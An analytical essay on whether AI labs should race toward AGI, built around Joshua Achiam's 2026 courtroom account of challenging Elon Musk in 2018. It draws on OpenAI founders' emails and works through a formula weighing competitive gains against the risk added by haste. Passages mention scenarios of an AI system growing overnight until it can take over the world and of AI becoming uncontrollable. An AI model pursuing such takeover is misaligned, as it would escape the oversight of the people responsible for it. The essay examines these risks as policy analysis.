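# Disagreements inside AI labs over racing toward AGI: the case for and against speed when rivals may arrive first

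## The 2018 quarrel at OpenAI and the terms of the debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it, and some of their employees believe both that AGI could do great harm and that somebody will build it whether or not they do. These beliefs have fed a disagreement inside the companies for about a decade. One camp argues that a careful developer should hurry because a less trustworthy one may otherwise get there first. The other argues that hurrying is a large part of the danger. The two camps have mostly argued privately, in emails and staff meetings. In May 2026, a man who had taken part in one of these arguments testified about it before a jury.

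On 13 May 2026, Joshua Achiam, then the chief futurist of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, told a federal court in Oakland, California, about a staff meeting in February 2018. At that meeting Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and its main early funder, announced that he was leaving. Lopatto and Field (2026), who posted from the courtroom for The Verge, reported that 50 or 60 people attended. That was close to everyone, since OpenAI had about 50 staff when Achiam joined the year before. Musk told them he had a conflict of interest because Tesla, his car company, would be hiring from the same pool of researchers. He also showed that he had little confidence in the path OpenAI was on.

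Musk then talked about DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and what would happen if DeepMind got to AGI first. *Live updates*, a log of the trial by the local television station KTVU, quotes Achiam as saying it sounded to him as though Musk "wanted to race towards AGI", building it very fast for fear that somebody else would "do the wrong thing with it". Achiam and a few colleagues thought that was a fairly unsafe idea, and he told Musk so in front of the whole staff.

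Achiam based his objection on how little anyone knew at the time. He told the jury that OpenAI's researchers did not know which technical path would lead to AGI, or whether to take seriously a science-fiction scenario in which engineers leave a system running overnight and return to find it clever enough to break encryption and take over the world. He claimed only that nobody could rule this out, and that, given what was understood then, Musk's proposal was "obviously unsafe and reckless". His argument also depends on the assumption that slower work would have resolved some of this uncertainty before anyone built AGI, though no reporter recorded him saying so.

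Musk took the challenge badly. The exchange grew tense, Achiam said, and Musk "snapped and called me a jackass".

Much of this is Achiam's inference. "Race" is his word for what Musk seemed to want, and none of the reporters quotes Musk using it or naming a timetable. The reports also differ on where Musk meant to do the work. In KTVU's account, he was starting his own research firm. Wired's courtroom report, *OpenAI Brings Its Ass to Court*, describes Achiam warning about AGI at Tesla, and Shopifreaks (2026), in a digest of the testimony, says Musk wanted to pursue it "in his own way". Tesla seems likelier, because it fits the reason Musk gave the staff, and he did not start his own AI company, xAI, until 2023.

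### Musk's denial, and a trophy

Musk had testified two weeks before Achiam. In Lopatto and Field's summary, he said he sometimes used strong language at work and might have said something like "don't be a jackass", but had never called anyone a jackass. *OpenAI Musk Altman Trial Features Donkey Statue as Evidence in Safety Dispute*, which relays Wired's coverage, adds his explanation that people heading in the wrong direction sometimes need language that gets them "out of their comfort zone". Achiam rejected this friendly explanation and thought Musk was simply upset that someone had challenged him.

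The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggested. Both allow that Musk may have used the word, but they disagree about whether he meant it as advice or as an insult. As Lopatto and Field reported it, Musk denied the insult but did not address the alleged plan to race, which is the part that matters here.

Achiam's account of the insult has some support. His colleagues David Luan and Dario Amodei, who led a safety team at OpenAI and now runs its competitor Anthropic, gave him a trophy for it, a small gold statue of the back half of a donkey inscribed "Joshua Achiam, never stop being a jackass for safety". Achiam says he received it at the next meeting. If so, people who had been in the room believed soon afterward that Musk had insulted him, which is better evidence than anyone's memory eight years later. The trophy is not evidence of what Musk had said about DeepMind.

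The Times of India also published the story before the trial opened, in *When Elon Musk told Sam Altman*. In that account, an intern questions Musk's judgment in front of the staff, and Musk calls him a "jackass" and storms out. The account may come from the same few witnesses, so it adds little independent support, but it does show that Achiam did not make up the episode for the jury.

News reports differ on two details, the first of which is Achiam's job. The Times of India called him an intern, as did Mint in a feature on the last day of testimony. Achiam testified that he had started as an intern in the summer of 2017 and become a full-time employee that December. He had therefore been on staff for about two months at the time of the meeting, working on safety research.

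The other is what the jury saw. OpenAI's lawyer Bradley Wilson handed the statue to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, and Musk's lawyers objected that it was irrelevant. She declined to take it as an exhibit. 爱范儿's *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026), an article in Chinese, quotes her as saying "I don't want it". The American Bazaar also reported that she kept the statue out of evidence, and no reporter describes the jurors seeing the statue itself.

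The reports conflict about a photograph of the trophy. Mint wrote that the judge allowed one into evidence, and Sofokleous10's *Το δικαστικό δράμα πίσω από το μεγαλύτερο «διαζύγιο» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), a Greek version of the same feature, says that the jurors saw it. The Verge's follow-up, *Here’s the jackass trophy that the jury didn’t get to see* (2026), describes a conditional ruling under which witnesses could talk about the trophy, but jurors would not see even a photo unless Musk's side gave a reason to show one. The Verge's reporters followed Achiam's testimony until he stepped down and noted that the jury did not get to see the trophy. Their account is more detailed and probably deserves more weight, though only the court's exhibit list could settle the matter.

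### OpenAI and DeepMind in early 2018

OpenAI was then a small nonprofit, a little over two years old, and ChatGPT was almost five years away. Achiam remembered OpenAI as something like an extension of a university lab, staffed mostly by doctoral students and recent graduates.

DeepMind was the leading AI laboratory. Google had bought it in 2014, and in 2016 its program AlphaGo defeated an eighteen-time world champion at Go, a board game that people had thought too dependent on intuition for a machine. That year DeepMind also released WaveNet, a neural network that learned to imitate human speech, as Big Think recounts in an extract from Gary Rivlin's book *AI Valley*. Musk was complaining to Sam Altman, another of OpenAI's founders and now its chief executive, that OpenAI had fallen hopelessly behind.

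In an interview years later, Musk explained why it would matter if Google won (Fortune, 2023). He said Google had "probably two-thirds of all the AI researchers in the world" and practically unlimited money and computing power, and that Larry Page, the co-founder in charge, did not care about safety. He also said Page had once called him a "speciesist" for taking the side of humans. This is Musk's recollection of a friendship that had since broken down, and the two-thirds figure is a guess. But Altman was also suspicious of Google, as one of his messages from May 2015 in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows.

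In 2018 the public was told only that Musk was leaving OpenAI's board to avoid conflicts with his work at Tesla, an explanation that Huddleston (2018) repeated from OpenAI's blog in *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group*. Five years later Semafor, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Musk had told Altman in early 2018 that OpenAI was fatally behind Google, had offered to take it over and run it himself, and had left when the other founders refused. According to a harsher timeline that OpenAI published during its legal fight with him, Musk demanded majority ownership and absolute control in the autumn of 2017, and in January 2018 predicted certain failure unless OpenAI merged into Tesla. OpenAI had every reason to portray Musk this way, though Semafor's sources gave a broadly similar account.

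The staff heard a disagreement about speed a few weeks after the founders had fallen out over control. The two disputes are hard to separate, because a person who says that the wrong people must not get AGI first is often also saying who the right people are, and Musk seems to have meant himself. Musk's victory would also have been a problem by the standard Altman described to the jury in 2026, when he said that OpenAI was founded partly to keep AGI from coming under any one person's control, however good that person's intentions.

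### What the lawsuit was about

*Musk v. Altman*, the case in which Achiam testified, was about OpenAI's founding mission, not racing. Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying that mission. According to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026), he claimed that he had funded a nonprofit to look after a revolutionary technology for everyone's benefit, and that the two men had turned it towards making money behind his back. The jury heard claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, had aided and abetted. Musk put his contribution at $38 million. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*, he wanted the court to undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company and remove Altman and Brockman.

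OpenAI's lawyers replied that nobody had promised Musk it would stay a nonprofit for ever, and that he had himself backed a for-profit structure so long as he controlled it. They called Achiam, who held OpenAI shares worth millions of dollars, because Musk had presented himself to the jury as a champion of AI safety and the story of the meeting undercut this. By then the judge had stopped further talk of AI as a threat to human existence. The jurors therefore heard that Musk had wanted to race and that Achiam had called it reckless, but almost nothing that would help them decide who was right. They did not have to decide that, because on 18 May they found that Musk had sued too late.

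### The terms

OpenAI's definition of AGI is a little narrower than the one given above, since it refers to most economically valuable work. The difference rarely matters to the argument about racing, because both definitions describe a system that could do a large share of the mental work people now do. Both sides of the argument assume that whoever has such a system first may gain a great deal of power.

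A *frontier developer*, or frontier lab, is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time. DeepMind was one in 2018, and OpenAI was trying to become one.

*Racing* means developing faster than one otherwise would because a rival may get there first. A developer that is racing would therefore slow down if it learned that all its rivals had given up, whereas a company that moves quickly because its customers want the product would not. In practice companies have both motives, and outsiders find it hard to tell how much of the speed comes from each.

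The rival may be another company or another state, and the argument changes depending on which it is. For Musk in February 2018, it was DeepMind. If he had gone on to build AGI at Tesla, he would have added another competitor to a field that already worried him because of DeepMind, and OpenAI would have had its former patron as a rival.

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. It differs from misuse, in which the system does what its owner wants but the owner wants something bad.

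### Two questions in one quarrel

Musk and Achiam were arguing about whether the world would be worse off if DeepMind, or another rival, reached AGI first, and whether hurrying is an acceptable way to prevent that. By Achiam's account, Musk thought the world would be worse off and took that as reason enough to hurry. Achiam objected to hurrying. The reported testimony doesn't show him defending DeepMind, and he could have agreed with everything Musk said about Google and still thought the plan reckless.

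Evidence about whether DeepMind's victory would be worse does little to settle whether hurrying was acceptable, and vice versa. To show that DeepMind's victory would be worse, Musk needed to compare developers by who controlled them, how careful they were, and what they would do with the power. His figure for Google's share of the world's researchers suggests that Google could win, not that its victory would be worse, and his evidence about its intentions was largely what Page had said to him. To show that hurrying was acceptable, he needed to know whether it would change who finished first and how much danger it would add. Musk thought OpenAI's own chances against Google were close to nil, so he also had to suppose that Tesla could do better.

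Musk and Achiam also seem to have had different disasters in mind. Musk feared that AGI's owner would do the wrong thing with it, which could happen even if the system worked perfectly. The system in Achiam's story grows overnight into something that can take over the world, and it is dangerous no matter who switched it on. If bad owners are the larger danger, it matters a great deal who wins, and some extra haste could be justified. But if misalignment is the larger danger and no developer yet knows how to prevent it, a careful lab winning is only slightly better than a careless one winning, and haste makes either outcome worse. Someone who takes both dangers seriously, as Musk and Achiam may well have done, has to ask how large each one is before deciding whether to hurry.

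## The argument for racing, step by step

On 25 May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman emailed Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. Since it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, and Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. The exchange appears in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

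Most of the case for racing is already in that email, though Altman skipped some steps. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. Somebody will build AGI whether or not this developer does.
2. Whoever builds it first gains a large and lasting advantage.
3. The rival most likely to win otherwise would handle AGI worse.
4. Going faster raises this developer's chance of being first.
5. The danger that haste adds is smaller than the danger it removes.

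OpenAI's founders wrote to one another quite openly about the first four. The fifth they mostly left unsaid.

### Who held the premises, and why

Altman claimed more about inevitability than the argument needs. He doubted that humanity could refrain from building AI, but the argument only requires a developer to believe that its own restraint wouldn't stop everyone else. That is much easier to believe, and in 2015 it was probably true of any small lab. But it doesn't show whether several developers could hold back together, or when AGI will arrive. If a rival would take ten years to build AGI without competition and seven with it, AGI arrives either way, but hurrying removes three years in which people might have learned to make it safer.

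Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified at the trial that whichever company develops AGI first "would have a very big advantage" and an ever larger lead over everyone else, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Musk's lawyers had called Russell as an expert, at $5,000 an hour. He was not recommending a race, and he also told the court that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity. The two claims are consistent, because a bigger advantage for the winner gives every company more reason to race.

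OpenAI had tried to keep Russell off the stand. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* reports that its lawyers dismissed his views as alarmist and argued that concerns about an AI race at the expense of safety had no bearing on the case. The Midas Project, a campaign group that OpenAI had subpoenaed in the same dispute, pointed out that OpenAI itself warns in its charter of such a race in the late stages of AGI development. The argument about relevance seems fair enough to deserve less outrage than it got, since a fear can be well founded and still have nothing to do with whether somebody broke a charitable trust. The charge of alarmism is harder to reconcile with the charter.

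The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing, but in *Against racing to AGI* they reconstruct the usual argument for why the lead would grow. In this argument, AGI could automate most or all labour, including research. Large numbers of AGI systems working together would then speed up science and the economy, and economic superiority would turn into military superiority. If the systems also improved AI itself, each advance would make the next one come sooner. At its extreme, this process would give the leader what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world.

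Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that arriving first would in itself bring such an advantage. If AI capability were measured in numbered levels, a developer at level 30 might overpower everyone at level 15 but have little power over a competitor at level 29. Followers can also catch up with fewer resources than leaders need to advance, for instance by training their own models on the leader's outputs. Or they can steal the model, since AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, and only the fifth would keep out a determined and well-funded state. A state that expected to lose permanently might even sabotage or bomb the leader's data centre. But AI that keeps finding more efficient ways to train AI could open up a large gap quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave the question open, which seems right.

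In a July 2017 email that OpenAI later published, Musk forwarded his colleagues an article about China's plans for AI and commented that "they will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". He saw this as a possible reason to change OpenAI's course. The risk of theft is also a reason to doubt that a lead would last.

OpenAI's founders were sure that their rival, DeepMind, would handle AGI worse. In February 2016 Musk wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, told Musk in an email that he and others shared Musk's concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". Tech Emails lists that email among the trial documents. Altman and Amodei have since expressed similar concerns about authoritarian states such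 as China.

They also had to explain why their own victory would be better. In June 2015, Altman proposed that a foundation own "the first general AI" and use it for the good of the world. A board of five, including himself and Musk, would decide the unclear cases. Musk replied "Agree on all". By March 2016, Brockman was telling a Wired fact checker that many AI agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check.

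These two plans don't fit together well. Arriving first matters less if many roughly equal systems can restrain one another, and a close second place may be good enough. But if the first system gives its owner a commanding lead, only the owner's good intentions restrain them. Musk's 2026 testimony leaned towards balance, which requires staying close to a rival but not beating it. He told the jury he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google.

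The founders believed most strongly that effort could change who won when they wrote about people and chips. In February 2016, Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though it might not pass 50%. He thought it was far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. He asked for "a high sense of urgency" but warned against rushing to hire weak researchers. Three days later, he told Brockman that OpenAI must get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind".

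In July 2017 Sutskever proposed a more concrete plan. He wanted to increase OpenAI's stock of graphics processors, the chips used for training neural networks, from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI group, had around 100,000. To make up the difference, he proposed to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to the designs of Cerebras, a chip start-up. With enough money, he wrote, OpenAI had a real chance of setting "the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

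Musk eventually concluded that extra effort on that scale was far from enough. In December 2018, after he had left, he put the probability of OpenAI being relevant at 0% and told its leaders to raise billions of dollars a year immediately or forget it. So he still thought OpenAI could move faster, but only by spending much more than it was. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt used Musk's competitiveness against him, telling jurors in his opening statement that Musk had cared about winning the AI race with Google, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026) reports. But Altman had argued for beating Google before Musk agreed to fund anything.

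The remaining question is how dangerous it is to hurry, and none of these emails includes an estimate. Altman asked that safety be "a first-class requirement", which states a hope without indicating the size of the risk. In January 2016 an outsider, whose name is redacted in the archive, warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to publish its work was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever took the warning seriously. He replied that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, and progress comes suddenly, open research could help someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware. He proposed that OpenAI become less open as AGI approached. The exchange was about secrecy, and nobody seems to have asked whether moving fast was dangerous too.

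Sutskever's plan of July 2017 predicted that in as little as four years an overnight experiment would use so much computing power that, given the right algorithm, there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". Seven months later Achiam was worrying about a system left running overnight. Sutskever didn't predict that the system would then take over the world, but he thought AGI might arrive while nobody was watching, and he asked for more chips in the same message.

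### When racing lowers the risk

The premises support opposing conclusions, so it helps to combine them in a formula. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to race against a single rival, and one of the two will build AGI first. The developer's chance of winning is q0 if it holds back and q1 if it races. The chance of catastrophe, whether through an accident or misuse, is r_own if the developer wins and r_rival if the rival wins. Racing adds d to either chance of catastrophe because everyone has less time to be careful.

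If the developer holds back, the total risk is

q0 × r_own + (1 − q0) × r_rival.

If it races, the total risk is

q1 × r_own + (1 − q1) × r_rival + d.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (q1 − q0)(r_rival − r_own) − d. Racing therefore lowers the total risk only if

(q1 − q0)(r_rival − r_own) > d.

We can call this the race condition. The left side is the improvement in the developer's odds of winning multiplied by how much safer its victory would be than a rival's, and the right side is the safety lost by racing.

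As a made-up example, suppose racing raises the developer's chance of winning from 20% to 40%, its victory carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and haste adds 3 percentage points to that risk.

| Chance of catastrophe if the rival wins | Total risk if the developer holds back | Total risk if it races, before adding d | Total risk if it races, with d of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 16% | 19% |
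| 50% | 42% | 34% | 37% |

In the first row, the rival is twice as dangerous as the developer, and racing doubles the developer's chance of winning but still makes the world slightly less safe. The gain is only 2 points, which is the 20-point increase in the chance of winning multiplied by the 10-point difference in safety. In the second row, the rival is five times as dangerous, and the gain of 8 points more than offsets the risk that racing adds. With these odds and this d, racing breaks even when the rival's victory is 15 points more dangerous than the developer's.

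So a developer can't justify racing just by showing that its rival is worse. It has to show that the rival is much worse or that racing greatly changes its odds of winning, and preferably both. Even if racing turned certain defeat into certain victory, the gain could not exceed the difference between the two developers' risks. If that difference is 10 percentage points, a race that adds more than 10 points of danger raises the total risk.

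The gap between r_own and r_rival depends on whether the winner's advantage lasts, though the formula has no separate term for this. Suppose the careful developer wins and the careless rival builds AGI six months later anyway. Unless the winner can use those months to stop the rival, or to protect everyone from what the rival builds, the world still faces most of the danger that winning was meant to avoid. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that misalignment or misuse could cause a catastrophe long after the first AGI, with a later system or under a different owner. An estimate of r_own has to include those later dangers, which brings it closer to r_rival.

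In August 2026, Musk offered a stranger version of the argument to the staff of Cursor, an AI coding company that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion. SpaceX had already merged with xAI, and The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* reports him saying that its AI unit had fallen behind and that he wasn't used to losing. Landymore (2026), relaying the same report in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, writes that Musk also said AI would inevitably become impossible for people to control, and that this was why SpaceX had to build it first.

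Landymore objects that if nobody will be able to control the technology, it hardly matters who builds it. In the formula, r_own and r_rival would be equal, the left side would be zero, and any danger from hurrying would be too much. This is a good objection to the remark as reported, but Musk had told the jury in April that a very smart AI would be like a very smart child, whom a parent can't control once it grows up but can raise to be honest and good. On that view, the builder's values matter even though no builder can keep control. The argument for racing would then work if someone knows how to instil values in an AI and Musk's company would do it better than its competitors. Landymore notes that Musk didn't coherently claim that his company would do it better.

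The evidence for the remark is thin. Pearl (2026), in *Not ‘Used to Losing’*, says the original report came from five anonymous insiders, and Landymore paraphrases Musk without quoting him. Pearl also sees the purchase as an attempt to catch up with OpenAI and especially Anthropic, which is an ordinary business motive. A founder who hates losing will tend to see a rival's victory as a disaster for the world when it is partly a disaster for himself, and so to overestimate r_rival.

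### If the rival speeds up too

The argument so far has treated the rival's behavior as fixed. Proponents of racing usually picture a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give illustrative payoffs. If neither side races, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. A side therefore gains by racing whether the other holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0).

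They then argue that a race is more dangerous than its proponents admit, and lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1. Each side still has reason to race, because if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. That changes only if a mutual race is worse than losing, with a payoff below 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow for this in a footnote, since human extinction may be much worse than a rival's domination. In that case, a developer who knew its rival would race regardless should let it win.

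Their better objection is that the rival's choice isn't fixed. If one side races, the other becomes more likely to race too, which offsets some of the first side's improved odds of winning. In the table, victory by the more dangerous rival carries a 50% chance of catastrophe. If that rival speeds up in response, and the developer's chance of winning rises from 20% to only 25% instead of 40%, the gain from racing falls from 8 points to 2. With d still at 3 points, racing now increases the total risk. In practice d would probably rise too, since both sides are hurrying.

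### Getting the benefits sooner

Some arguments for speed would hold even if there were no rival. The simplest is that AGI, if it is aligned and people use it well, might cure diseases, slow ageing and make everyone much richer. It is better to have these benefits earlier, and people who are ill now may never have them if they are delayed by a few years.

This argument deserves weight, and even a company with no competitors could use it to justify moving fast. But delaying the benefits of AGI is a much smaller loss than forfeiting them permanently. If AGI would produce the same benefit every year for a century, and a catastrophe would forfeit all of it, then arriving a year sooner gains one year of benefits. Adding 1 percentage point to the chance of catastrophe loses one year of benefits on average. Each year saved therefore justifies at most about 1 percentage point of extra risk, before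 counting anyone the catastrophe kills.

The risk worth taking to get AGI a year sooner depends on whose future counts. Someone who cares only about the next 40 years, because they care mainly about people now alive, would accept up to 2.5 percentage points of added risk of catastrophe to save a year. Someone who counts a thousand years would accept up to a tenth of a point. People who agree about the danger may therefore still disagree about how fast to go. The benefits arrive only if the AI works as intended and its owners behave well, so a developer who thinks catastrophe is likely can't count them in full.

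### Working at the frontier

Sutskever began his 2017 plan by saying that a company trying to build safe AGI needed to have the best AI results each year. Since Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, the company has used a fuller version of this argument to justify its existence. Anthropic argues that safety researchers need to study the most capable models, and that a company with such models is listened to when governments write rules and when other developers decide what counts as normal practice.

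The point about research has some merit. Methods that work on a weak system may fail on a strong one, and researchers can't find out without a strong one to test. Capable systems may also help with the research. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability to work on aligning its successors, but the company disbanded the team responsible in 2024.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing leaves less time for this research. Suppose development runs twice as fast during a race. A model that would have been the best available for a year is now the best for six months, so researchers have half as long to study it or use it in their work before a more capable one replaces it. The same happens at each level of capability. By the time developers reach a dangerous level, they have done less safety work than they would have at the slower pace, even if every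 researcher has worked just as hard.

I think a frontier lab can fairly answer that it doesn't set the pace. If competitors will replace the best model in six months whatever the lab does, it can have six months with such a model or none. But that answer only justifies keeping up. The argument for being at the frontier is weakest for the lab that is ahead, because if it releases something better than its competitors have and so provokes them to hurry, it shortens the time for everyone, including its own safety team.

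It also assumes that the lab would stop if its research turned up something alarming. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer stays safe as long as the capability of its systems remains below the level it knows how to handle. Safety research raises that level, and testing shows how close the systems are to it. The developer has to hold back when they are about to cross it, so testing is of little use if the company will carry on regardless of the results.

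The value of having influence over the rules depends largely on what a company uses it to ask for. Altman told Musk in 2015 that their project would obviously "comply with/aggressively support all regulation". A decade later OpenAI was arguing against particular rules, such as restrictions on training with copyrighted material, saying they would hurt the United States in its race with China. Copyright has little to do with catastrophe, so this is weak evidence about how OpenAI would treat safety rules. Still, it shows that a frontier company can use its influence to loosen rules as well as to tighten them, and can cite the race as its reason.

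### Avoiding a sudden jump later

In 2023 Altman also argued that moving early would keep each advance in AI small and give people time to adjust to it. Chips get better and more plentiful every year. If developers held back, the world would accumulate computing power that nobody was using to train advanced AI, a stock researchers call a *compute overhang*. Whoever resumed work could use it all at once, and AI might leap several levels in a few months.

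This is an argument about safety, unlike the appeal to benefits. If it is right, going faster now makes a later catastrophe less likely, and d could be small or even negative. The argument would have been strongest around the time Musk quarreled with Achiam. Sutskever thought in 2016 that researchers lacked the key ideas for AGI, and in 2017 he expected the hardware for neural networks to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. If the ideas had come late in such a period, researchers would already have had a great deal of hardware to run them on. Musk could have told the staff that early work was the cautious choice, though nobody reports that he did.

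The weak point is the assumption that chips will keep improving at the same rate whether or not AI companies hurry. Demand from those companies is among the main reasons manufacturers build such chips. Under Sutskever's plan, OpenAI would increase its hardware spending exponentially each year and seek exclusive rights to a new design, which would enlarge the supply it proposed to use up. If developers slowed down and bought fewer chips, manufacturers would presumably make fewer, and the stock available at the end of the pause would be smaller. An agreement that limited chips as well as training would shrink it further.

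Altman's argument also depends on there being unused computing power. A developer that already trains on nearly all the computing power it can afford doesn't prevent a jump by going faster. It only reaches the next level sooner, and it needs another reason to want that. OpenAI gave one in December 2024, in its public reply to Musk's lawsuit, when it wrote that it was "critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI".

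## Whether one developer is safer than another

Racing can lower the total risk only if a rival's victory would be more dangerous than one's own, meaning that r_rival − r_own in the race condition is positive. Nobody can measure this difference directly, because it depends on how companies would behave with more power than any of them has had. The people who estimate it also tend to work for one of the competitors. This was true of OpenAI's founders, and the emails and testimony from the trial record a good deal of what they thought about Google and one another.

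### What the founders feared about DeepMind

Musk testified that he once asked Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived. Page called him a "speciesist" during that argument, according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). Fortune (2026) remarked that Musk traced the entire story of OpenAI to that insult. Musk gave Page's attitude as the reason "We had to have a counterpoint against Google", as quoted in Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it’s not OK to ‘loot a charity’* (2026).

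If Page meant it, the difference between r_rival and r_own could be very large, since an owner who doesn't mind human extinction has little reason to spend money preventing it. But Page may have been teasing, or arguing for the sake of it. Even if he was sincere, his remark is weak evidence of how Google's engineers would test a system before releasing it.

The case against Hassabis was vaguer. Brockman testified that Musk brought him up "many, many times" and was "fixated" on him. The first thing Brockman recalled Musk asking at a dinner about AI was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?", according to a Verge article that Digitpatrox reposted.

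PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* collects the trial exhibits on Hassabis. On 16 February 2018, Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, wrote to Musk that there was a "very low probability of a good future if someone doesn't slow Demis down". She thought Musk could do it, but he doubted that he could "in a meaningful way" and suggested they talk by phone. OpenAI dates Musk's farewell meeting with the staff to 20 February, so the exchange fits Achiam's memory that Musk was thinking about DeepMind.

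Nobody names anything Hassabis had done wrong in the messages that PC Gamer quotes. The closest is Musk's phrase about a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", which he didn't explain. The founders wrote mostly about how good DeepMind was. AI Directory reports that Musk, in a 2016 email, compared DeepMind to the Super Bowl and OpenAI to the Puppy Bowl, a televised spoof played by puppies. When he wrote in December 2018 that humanity's future was "in the hands of Demis", he linked to an article about AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. A strong chess program is some evidence that DeepMind might win, but not of what it would do next, and the founders seem to have confused the two questions.

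Another exhibit, an undated note, suggests that fear wasn't the only motive. PC Gamer attributes it to Altman, though the authorship is uncertain. The writer mentions "race dynamics vs Demis + brain + whatever", where "brain" probably means Google Brain, and concludes "gotta get there first". The writer later adds that "Being the Kings of AI is not so bad".

Judgments about a rival's leader also go out of date. In August 2026 Google reshuffled the leadership of its AI work, and Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) quotes a former employee, Peter J. Liu, as writing that "Demis is no longer head of DeepMind". Anyone who had raced for eight years to keep AGI out of Demis Hassabis's hands would now need a different reason to race.

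### The warning about an "AGI dictatorship"

In the summer of 2017 OpenAI's founders agreed that they would need a for-profit company to raise enough money. Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control and the job of chief executive. Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted, but on 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake.

In the email, which OpenAI later published, they wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's concern that Hassabis could create one. They therefore thought it unwise to give Musk a position that would let him become a dictator, when they could design a company that prevented this.

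They expected Musk to keep control as AGI came closer, "despite current intent to the contrary", though they didn't accuse him of planning a dictatorship. He had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because once the company was really on track to AGI, it would matter more than any individual in it.

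Musk replied nine minutes later and did not mention dictatorship. "Guys, I've had enough," he wrote. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was a fool paying for their start-up.

Musk had given a better answer the week before, in an email of 13 September. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". Investors led by Musk would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. The board would then grow to 12 people, or more like 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". With 16 directors, Musk would have a quarter of the votes. He added that if everyone else they had invited turned out to be against them, "we should probably lose".

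This was a reasonable plan for sharing power, but under the same proposal, all but one of the existing directors had to approve each new director. Musk's four appointees could therefore have blocked every addition and kept their four-to-three majority. His control would have shrunk only if he still wanted it to when the time came, and Brockman and Sutskever doubted that he would.

Altman described a similar problem to the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He said Musk claimed to want control only in the early days but wouldn't sign a contract saying so. The other founders asked what would happen to his control if he died. By Altman's account, Musk replied roughly that he hadn't "thought about it a ton", but "maybe I should pass it to my children". Altman called this a "particularly hair-raising moment".

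Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* puts it more strongly, reporting that Altman said Musk wanted control to pass to his children. Altman himself described an offhand answer to a question Musk had barely considered. Neither outlet reports a reply from Musk, who had finished testifying almost two weeks earlier. In his testimony about the 2017 negotiations, Musk defended his demands on financial grounds: he was OpenAI's biggest backer and thought his equity should reflect that. Most investors would say the same, but that argument doesn't explain why the biggest backer should control AGI.

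The question about his death was a good one, though he answered it casually. If AGI brings a lasting advantage, r_own has to account for whoever inherits the company as well as its founder.

Brockman and Sutskever had doubts about Altman too, and told him in the same email that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgments. They asked whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation" and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of money within two or three years had clouded their thinking. In 2023 Sutskever and other directors removed Altman as chief executive, and he returned five days later after employees protested. Former directors told the court they had acted because of a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight". Altman answered "I believe so" when Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked him whether he was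 completely trustworthy.

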